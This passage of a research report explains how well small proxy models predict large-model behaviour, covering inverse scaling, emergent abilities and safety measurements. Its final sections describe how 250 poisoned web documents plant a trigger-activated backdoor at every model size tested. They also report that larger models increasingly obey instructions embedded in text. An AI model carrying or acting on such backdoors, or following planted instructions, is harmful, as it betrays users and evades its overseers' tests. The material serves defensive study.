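- The model imitates human mistakes in its training text (one task, on logical deduction).
- The model does an easier task that resembles the real one (four tasks). Asked what a beagle is not, it may choose "dog" over "pigeon". Researchers call the easier task a distractor.
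- Correct but misleading examples in the prompt, the text given to the model, suggest the wrong rule (two tasks).

### Hindsight neglect

One of the two tasks with misleading examples, hindsight neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and happens to win. His expected gain in dollars was

$$0.06 \times 5 - 0.94 \times 50 = -46.70$$

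so the correct answer is no.

The prompt starts with ten solved examples, in which every bet with a positive expected gain wins and every bet with a negative one loses. The examples therefore fit two rules, judging a bet by its expected gain or judging it by its outcome. The two rules give opposite answers on every test question, so a model that guesses scores about 50%, one that looks only at the outcome scores 0%, and one that works out the expected gain scores 100%.

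In the contest, small models scored about 50%, and scores fell below that at about $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. The larger models had apparently learned a wrong rule.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same questions to Google's PaLM models. The largest had taken almost five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. They also tried a prompt with an example of step-by-step reasoning:

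| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Original prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2.4\times10^{20}$ | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | $3.7\times10^{22}$ | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | 88.3% | 97.1% |

With the original prompt, the score falls and then rises as models get larger, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. If each answer comes from one of the two rules or from a guess, the 8-billion-parameter model must have followed the outcome on at least 60% of the questions, and the largest model must have used the expected gain on at least 77%.

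A developer who had tested only the two smallest models would have concluded that size does harm, and a straight line through their scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, would predict a score below zero at 62 billion parameters. Comparing the first and third models would have suggested that size makes no difference. (The smallest model also trained on far less text than the other three, so the first drop may not be due to size alone.)

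### How many tasks turned upward

Wei and colleagues ran all eleven tasks on the same four models. The scores are percentages, except for the task of ignoring an instruction, where the measure is loss and lower is better:

| Task | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence, errors included | Memorised text | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
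| Give a famous saying a new ending | Memorised text | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Use a symbol with a new meaning | Memorised text | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Ignore an instruction inside a text (loss) | Memorised text | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Judge a logical deduction | Imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Break a repeating pattern | Distractor | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
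| Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Round to significant figures | Distractor | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Pick the fact that adds information | Distractor | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Judge a bet (hindsight neglect) | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |

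By their count, six tasks were U-shaped, four still showed inverse scaling and one improved throughout. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, rounding and hindsight neglect, so the recovery was less complete than the count suggests. But three of the four inverse-scaling tasks also improved slightly at the last increase in model size. The count therefore depends on how large an improvement must be for a task to be classed as U-shaped.

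The correct answer to every question in the logic task is "Yes", so a small model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks without doing any logic. The fall in accuracy from 100% to 0% may show little more than a change in which word the model tends to output.

Results for GPT-4 were mixed too. Accuracy on hindsight neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on the task with famous sayings.

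Wei and colleagues suggest that U-shaped scaling has three stages. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium models can do only the distractor task, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. This explanation fits hindsight neglect well, but they did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues found the tasks involving memorised text or imitation harder to predict, because a larger model might either learn when to depart from its training text or follow it more closely.

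The opposite reversal is more dangerous for a developer who relies on proxy models. In one task, the model has to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions they contain. In several model families, performance improved until about $10^{21}$ training operations, as the models learned to copy and capitalise, then got worse as they began to obey the instructions. A developer whose proxy models all used less compute than that would see only the improvement, but a training run with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 36,000 times $10^{21}$ operations.

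### 115 problems and a request to be brief

The contest tasks were mostly designed to trip models up. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for inverse scaling in five standard benchmarks instead, using 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of 1,485 problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion, with an average gap of 28.4 percentage points. The larger models did better on 715.

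Hakim suspected that larger models wrote too much and made mistakes along the way. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones, with and without a request for a short answer. The request raised the larger models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' by about 3 points, so the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The larger models overtook the small ones on school mathematics and science questions, but the gap hardly changed on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

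The size of this effect is uncertain. Large models had tended to fail the 115 selected problems, so almost any new prompt would probably have raised the large models' scores. Only four of the 31 models had 70 billion parameters or more, so chance could have greatly affected the result on any one problem. The small models' scores, which the selection should have inflated, fell only slightly, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But Hakim didn't try the short prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have hurt performance.

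The scoring program may also have contributed. It marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice, which is more likely with a long answer. It read 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen answers correctly, but misread answers could be more common among problems selected for failure. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the larger models in this test were especially likely to give long answers.

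### 375 cases in models that read images

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied 19 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They compared every pair of models within each of four families on groups of at least 20 questions of the same type. They counted a case of inverse scaling whenever the smaller model got at least five more questions right.

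Inverse scaling appeared in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. One of the largest drops was on a jigsaw task with 150 questions, where a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. However, the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and in the part that processes images, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

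With so many comparisons, some cases will arise by chance. Only 16 of the 375 remained statistically significant after a correction for all 10,434 comparisons. By the same test, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478. Most of the affected curves went up and down instead of falling steadily. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one was ahead by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons.

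They then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model kept its lead of at least five questions in 96 cases, and the result reversed in 101. The smaller model's own accuracy fell in 251 of the 375 cases, so these results don't mean that reasoning fixed the rest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

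### Forecasts that are better by one score and worse by another

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ranked models by an index of benchmark scores, not by size, and had them forecast events in a simulated strategy game (*Is Capability a Liability?*). For some questions, the models gave the probability of an event, such as a treasury growing beyond a certain value. For others, they gave a range of likely values, including one they thought the result had a 90% chance of staying below.

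For the first kind of question they used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). For the second they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up this squared error over every possible threshold and so depends on how far off the forecast was. Lower scores are better on both.

On the longest forecasts, more capable models did better by the Brier score but worse by CRPS. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was 0.45 by the Brier score and −0.42 by CRPS (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

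A made-up example shows how both can be true. A cautious model gives a 70% chance that a treasury will exceed 100 coins and a 90% chance that it will stay below 300. A more capable model detects rapid growth and gives a 90% chance that the treasury will exceed 100 and a 90% chance that it will stay below 3,000. Growth then stops, and the treasury ends at 150. On whether the treasury exceeds 100, the cautious model's Brier score is 0.09 and the capable model's is 0.01, where lower is better. But in the part of CRPS that scores the upper value, the penalty is a tenth of any overshoot, which is 15 for the cautious model and 285 for the capable one.

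Simulated epidemics supported this explanation. More capable models made worse forecasts by CRPS when cases grew exponentially and then fell (a correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality), but better ones when growth was linear before a similar drop (0.61). The pattern also appeared in 1,339 state-level measles seasons from before the vaccine, where the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

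The comparison that came closest to isolating size used Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after further training to follow instructions. Both the greater size and the further training made the epidemic forecasts worse.

### Model, prompt or metric

These causes overlap, since a prompt can expose a weakness that only larger models have, but the prompt seems to matter a lot. Adding one solved example turned all four of PaLM's remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat. In the forecasting work, telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country changed the correlation from −0.49 to 0.39, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. The strongest evidence that the model itself causes the decline comes from tasks such as the famous sayings, where nearly every model family declined similarly with the same prompt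 and metric.

The metric is the easiest thing to check, because a developer can score the same proxy-model answers in several ways without extra training. This would show whether the trend depends on the metric. The choice of metric can also make gradual progress look sudden, which is one point in the dispute over emergent abilities. But two metrics that agree on small models may disagree on a large one, because a proxy model too weak to recognise exponential growth won't overshoot it.

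Prompts also take little compute to test, but their effects change with model size. Hakim's request for short answers helped the larger models and slightly hurt the small ones. With step-by-step prompting, PaLM's smallest model scored 0.8% on repeating sentences, while the largest scored 98.1%. A developer who chooses a prompt using proxy models could therefore reject one that would suit the target model. However, the developer can try other prompts on the finished model without retraining it.

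A change in what the model has learned is the hardest to foresee. For hindsight neglect, a developer could add questions on which both rules give the same answer. A proxy model that did well on those and badly on the original questions would have learned the wrong rule, but the developer still wouldn't know at what size a model would switch to the right one. McKenzie and colleagues knew of no way to predict that size for any task. If all the proxy models were trained with well under $10^{22}$ operations, their scores would probably all be close to 50%, with no trend to extrapolate.

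## Emergent abilities: sudden gains with scale and the dispute over them

Researchers use "emergent" for abilities that show up only in larger models. Since 2023, they have disagreed about how many of these abilities appear suddenly and how many only seem to because of the scoring method.

### The first examples

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. One of the paper's dozens of examples was MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with up to about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing. The largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, trained with about 50 times as much compute, scored 60.0% and 67.6%.

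On other tasks, the first model to do better than guessing was larger or smaller:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Answer truthfully where people often don't | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0\times10^{23}$ |
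| Judge whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |

GPT-3's largest model did no better than chance on the last task, which misled its developers into suspecting its architecture or training objective. They proposed training a different kind of model of similar size, but PaLM later managed the task without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

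The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is built and trained. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### Ten tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that steady progress can look like a jump if the score gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

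| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

When an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% removes two mistakes from the average answer but hardly changes the score, while raising it from 90% to 99% removes less than one mistake and adds 55 points. A short test makes the early progress even harder to see, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

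Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers jumped with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. The researchers also deliberately produced apparent emergence in small image-processing networks by scoring them with a cut-off.

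They then found that two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and picking the right option, accounted for over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the most widely used metrics would top such a count even if they had no effect on whether an ability looked emergent.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answer fell while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what model size accuracy would start to rise.

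The jump can still matter to users, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. But this kind of jump is the easiest for developers to forecast. They can measure accuracy per token on proxy models, extrapolate it, and calculate the score for whole answers. The result is approximate because a model's mistakes on different tokens are not independent. Heineman and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of the model's predictions made small experiments better at predicting the performance of large models.

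### A threshold in the loss

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. A model gets full credit for a question as soon as the right option becomes slightly more probable than the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a smoothly rising score that crosses a fixed threshold. Accuracy on the whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size; otherwise it rises gradually.

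Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The jumps disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that this test can be misleading. A model that gives each of four options a 25% probability has a Brier score of

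$$0.75^2 + 3\times0.25^2 = 0.75$$

On four-option questions, a model that picks an option at random, gives it 70% and gives the others 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a school mathematics test, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, it remained when the researchers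 measured the probability that models assigned to the correct option. The Brier score fell earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

Scores began to improve suddenly at the threshold, then rose gradually. The sudden start is still a problem for anyone extrapolating from below the threshold. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens each. These models scored close to guessing on the four tests, so a developer using the whole set as proxies could have found no trend.

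Plotting scores against loss helps once the threshold is known, because developers can predict the loss of a large run fairly well and so estimate which run will cross it. But they need at least one model past the threshold to locate it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to this data and this tokenizer.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. They taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between.

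As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once that share was large enough. A researcher who trained a single model at each size could see a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the groups weren't an artifact of the original metric.

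They found a similar split on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. In each of 80 runs per data mix, they reset the last attention layer and output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level with only 10%.

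These groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer with an option letter, rather than in how much knowledge it had. This may also explain part of the MMLU threshold in Du and colleagues' models, but not the thresholds in mathematics, where the model writes out its own answer.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden gains in Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints. They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the right token stayed very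 low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints.

At that moment, several attention heads began to attend to the right earlier tokens. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the ability. Although the experiment explains the jump, the same method can't forecast one because it requires a model that has already learned the task.

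The developer can also take advantage of chance by repeating small runs. If 20% of runs at some size succeed, a single run will probably fail, but ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one success. Ten small runs can cost far less than one large one, and a single success shows that the recipe can produce the ability.

Repeating training runs doesn't help if the model is below a minimum capacity. In the addition experiments, no one-layer model succeeded on longer numbers, however wide it was, even though it learned the training lengths perfectly. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, though they were not yet the majority. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers. For such tasks, a narrow proxy with the target's full depth could succeed even though a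 shallow one would always fail.

### Why a curve may not predict its own break

A structural break is a point where the formula that described the data so far stops applying. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for breaks. With one break, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $y$ is the error, $x$ is the quantity that grows (such as model size or training data), and $a$ is the error that remains at any scale. Far below the break at $d$, the large bracket is very close to 1 and the rest of the error falls as $x^{-c_0}$. Far above the break, it falls faster, as $x^{-(c_0+c_1)}$. The constant $f$ sets how gradual the change is.

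Whether small runs give any warning depends mostly on $f$. With $c_1=2$, the reducible error, $y-a$, falls below the earlier trend by these amounts:

| Scale | Gradual break ($f=1$) | Sharp break ($f=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way to the break | 17% | Less than 0.00001% |
| Halfway | 56% | 0.02% |
| At the break | 75% | 13% |
| Twice the break | 89% | 75% |

A developer whose measurements vary by 1% would detect the gradual break early but would not detect the sharp one even halfway to it. Before a sharp break, the data contain almost no information about $d$ or $c_1$, so a better fitting program can't recover them.

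Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer on four-digit addition, and its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples, well past this break, even though each point was an average of more than 1,000 runs. Their formula is useful once the data cover a break, and it gave the most accurate extrapolations of five formulas on 75% of the language tasks they tried.

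### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold early

If the usual score doesn't predict a sudden gain, a developer can look for another measurement that does. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data lowered the required scale further.

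They described a model's score as

$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

where $L$ is the loss from pretraining, $B$ is the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which improvement starts and $A$ is how fast the score then rises. They fine-tuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, $D$, and fitted

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

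| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues contrast this with the thousandfold lead in compute that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. If data grows with model size, a model trained with four times the compute is only twice as large.

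Even these figures come from a lenient test, which counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. According to the refitted formula for DeepMind's runs, lowering the loss by 0.1 from the level reached with $10^{22}$ operations takes about eight times as much compute. A prediction could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than how far ahead it was predicting, although many predictions were much closer than 0.1.

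The method did correctly predict that models trained on a newer dataset would improve on MMLU earlier than models trained on an older one. This is useful for choosing data when every proxy model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues also applied it to APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

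Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning works. It may bring out an ability that the small model already has, or speed up a change that would otherwise need more pretraining. Fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills. The hints in *Hinted Scaling Laws* serve a similar purpose to fine-tuning.

### Thresholds in reinforcement learning

Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earn rewards more likely. On tasks with checkable answers, a program can assign the rewards. Reinforcement learning adds another source of sudden gains, because training has no successful attempts to reinforce until the model solves at least some of the problems.

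*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examined tasks that models could not solve before this training. Afterwards, the models solved 22.6% of these tasks at least one time in eight, and on those they succeeded about 60% of the time on average. The paper attributes the jump to success rates multiplying across steps. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will almost never solve a ten-step problem, but at 95% per step it will succeed about 60% of the time. Measuring success on single steps beforehand might therefore show which tasks are close to becoming solvable.

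*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) estimates such a threshold before training starts. In an artificial world, an agent had to learn to change course after its own failures. Whether it discovered the new action depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to contain a success with it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then among $M$ groups of $G$ attempts the expected number is

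$$M\left(1-(1-p)^G\right)$$

With 1,000 groups of 16, this gives about 16 successful groups if $p$ is one in 1,000, but only 0.16 if it is one in 100,000. Both models would look equally incapable on a 50-question test. The fitted threshold predicted the outcome for training settings between those already tried, but not for new model sizes, so a developer can't yet use it to predict a target model's result from a proxy's.

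Short training runs can also test how close a model is to acquiring an ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a public language model, using artificial school mathematics problems. Early checkpoints gained little, later ones improved when correct answers were rewarded, and still later ones abruptly began to show large gains even when rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about the right answer, so these gains suggest that the model could already nearly do the task. Fine-tuning on worked examples showed the same three stages. The paper plots the best of several runs, which makes the gains look larger than in a typical run. The random-reward gains also came later in a newer model, OLMo-3.

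### Telling the cases apart

The evidence supports neither side's strongest claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. For a developer with only small models, there are three cases:

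| Case | What small models show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The metric makes the jump | Steady progress on a continuous measure of the same answers | Four-digit addition by GPT-3 |
| A real transition that small models foreshadow | No progress on the usual test, but success after fine-tuning or with some random seeds | MMLU with fine-tuning |
| A real transition that they don't foreshadow | No progress on any measure tried | Adding longer numbers with a one-layer model |

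The first test of a sudden gain is to rescore the existing answers with a continuous measure and add more questions. The measure has to track correct answers, since a Brier score may fall only because the model has become less confident. If the measure improves steadily with model size and extrapolating it predicts the scores of a somewhat larger model, the original metric probably caused the apparent jump.

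If performance stays flat, the developer can repeat the small runs with different seeds, fine-tune the small models on the task, and try narrow proxies with more layers. König and colleagues write that researchers can't, by definition, study an emergent behaviour with proxies below its threshold. This claim is too strong for abilities that fine-tuning can reveal early, but it holds for any ability that none of these tests can bring out.

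One success on these tests proves that small models can foreshadow the ability, but repeated failures don't rule it out, because another prompt or more fine-tuning data might have worked. Each test also needs questions about a particular ability, so developers can't use these tests to look for an ability nobody has thought of.

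## Safety properties measured across model sizes

A regulator would care more about whether a new model refuses harmful requests, tells users the truth about what it has done, and stays within the task they gave it than about whether it can add four-digit numbers. Measurements of these safety properties span a smaller range of scales than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. Whether a finding carries over to larger models can also depend on the units researchers use to state it.

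### 250 documents at every size

Companies train models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so they can miss the backdoor.

Earlier work on data poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, the attack gets harder as datasets grow because the attacker must supply more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.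 They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger, which does little harm and is easy to measure. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The effect was measured in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

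A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, and these two effects probably offset each other. Dilution seems to be weak, since halving or doubling the clean data made little difference at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues also continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

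### A limit as a percentage and as a count

Suppose that a developer runs this experiment only on the 600-million-parameter model, finds that 100 documents are harmless, and wants to turn the result into a limit for larger runs. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them make up 0.0014% of the model's 12 billion training tokens. If the developer states the limit as that percentage, it allows more documents as the dataset grows:

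| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.0014% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 333 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1,167 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2,167 |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 125,000 |

The percentage limit fails at the next size, where it allows 333 documents even though 250 are enough to compromise the model. At 13 billion parameters, it allows almost nine times 250. A limit of 100 documents would have held at all four sizes. ICH's advice about scale-independent terms applies here too, because the count describes the hazard at every size tested, while the percentage does so at only one.

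The last row of the table is an extrapolation to 15 trillion tokens, 58 times the 260 billion used in the experiment's largest training run. The count might rise or fall over that range. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bowen and colleagues, who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, so a developer would be wise to treat 100 as an upper limit that may need to be lowered.

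A small run can therefore help to set the limit, but it can't check whether the full dataset meets it. Suppose a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 250 poisoned documents. A random sample of 12 billion tokens would include about 12 of the poisoned documents, far too few to create the backdoor, so a proxy model trained on that sample would show no sign of it. The developer could reproduce the hazard by training the proxy on all 250, but would first have to know which documents were poisoned.

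Inspecting a small sample of the data by hand can miss the poisoned documents, just as testing small samples of polio vaccine can miss live virus. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a random inspection has to cover about 1.2% of the dataset, whatever its size. If all documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, that is 86,000 documents for the smallest model and 107 million for a run of 15 trillion tokens. The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned document when reading it.

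The result is solid, but only for simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They cite one study in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but those backdoors were not inserted during pretraining. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, may need more poisoned documents, and that number may well change with model size.

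### K2-Horizon at six sizes

*K2-Horizon* measures a much wider range of safety properties on its six models, whose recipes are broadly similar. It describes two evaluations. In the first, each model answered 16,458 chat prompts from 88 tests, and another company's model graded the answers from 0 to 1. In the second, each model worked as an agent on 254 malicious and 57 harmless tasks in a sealed-off environment with a browser, files and a command line. The main measure for malicious tasks was how often the model gave no usable help.

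| Property | Pattern as models grow | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: refusing plainly harmful requests | Rises | 0.873 at 0.9B, 0.976 at 375B |
| Chat: resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | Close to the flagship's level from 7B up | 0.918 at 375B |
| Chat: recognising physical hazards, staying factual, not flattering the user | Clearly weaker below 7B | – |
| Chat: answering harmless requests that sound harmful | Flat | 0.475 and 0.505 on two hard tests at 375B |
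| Chat: ignoring instructions planted in a prompt | Flat | 0.705 at 375B |
| Agent: no help with harmful tool use | Rises, then flat | 60% at 0.9B, 80% to 85% above |
| Agent: no help with writing malicious code | Rises, then falls | 37.5% at 0.9B, 100% from 3.7B to 36B, 75% at 375B |
| Agent: no help with running malicious code | Low at every size | 0% at 0.9B, 30.8% at 32B, 23.1% at 375B |
| Agent: no help with harmful web tasks | No trend | 90% at 0.9B, 40% at 3.7B, 65% at 7B, 45% at 32B, 65% at 375B |

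Of the safety properties measured, refusal in chat behaves most like loss. It improves with model size, and the team describes the change as gradual. The smallest model failed on 12.7% of the chat prompts and the largest on 2.4%, a fivefold difference that is easy to miss in the refusal scores because they are all near the maximum. A developer who tested the recipe only at 0.9 billion parameters would have underestimated how well larger models refuse. Underestimating refusal is safer than overestimating it, but it could lead the developer to reject a good recipe.

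The team concludes that the flat scores result from the recipe rather than scale, so one change to the recipe could improve all six models. Its previous model, K2-V2, offers some support because it used a different recipe and had very different scores on two measures. K2-V2 and the new flagship have the same overall chat score, 0.901, but K2-V2 scored higher on resisting jailbreaks (0.967 against 0.918) and much lower on answering harmless requests (0.637 against 0.800). The overall score differs by only 0.016 between the 32B model and the flagship. However, a remedy can work at only some sizes even when the weakness is equally bad at all of them, so the team would have to test the remedy at two or more sizes.

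### Small counts and different post-training

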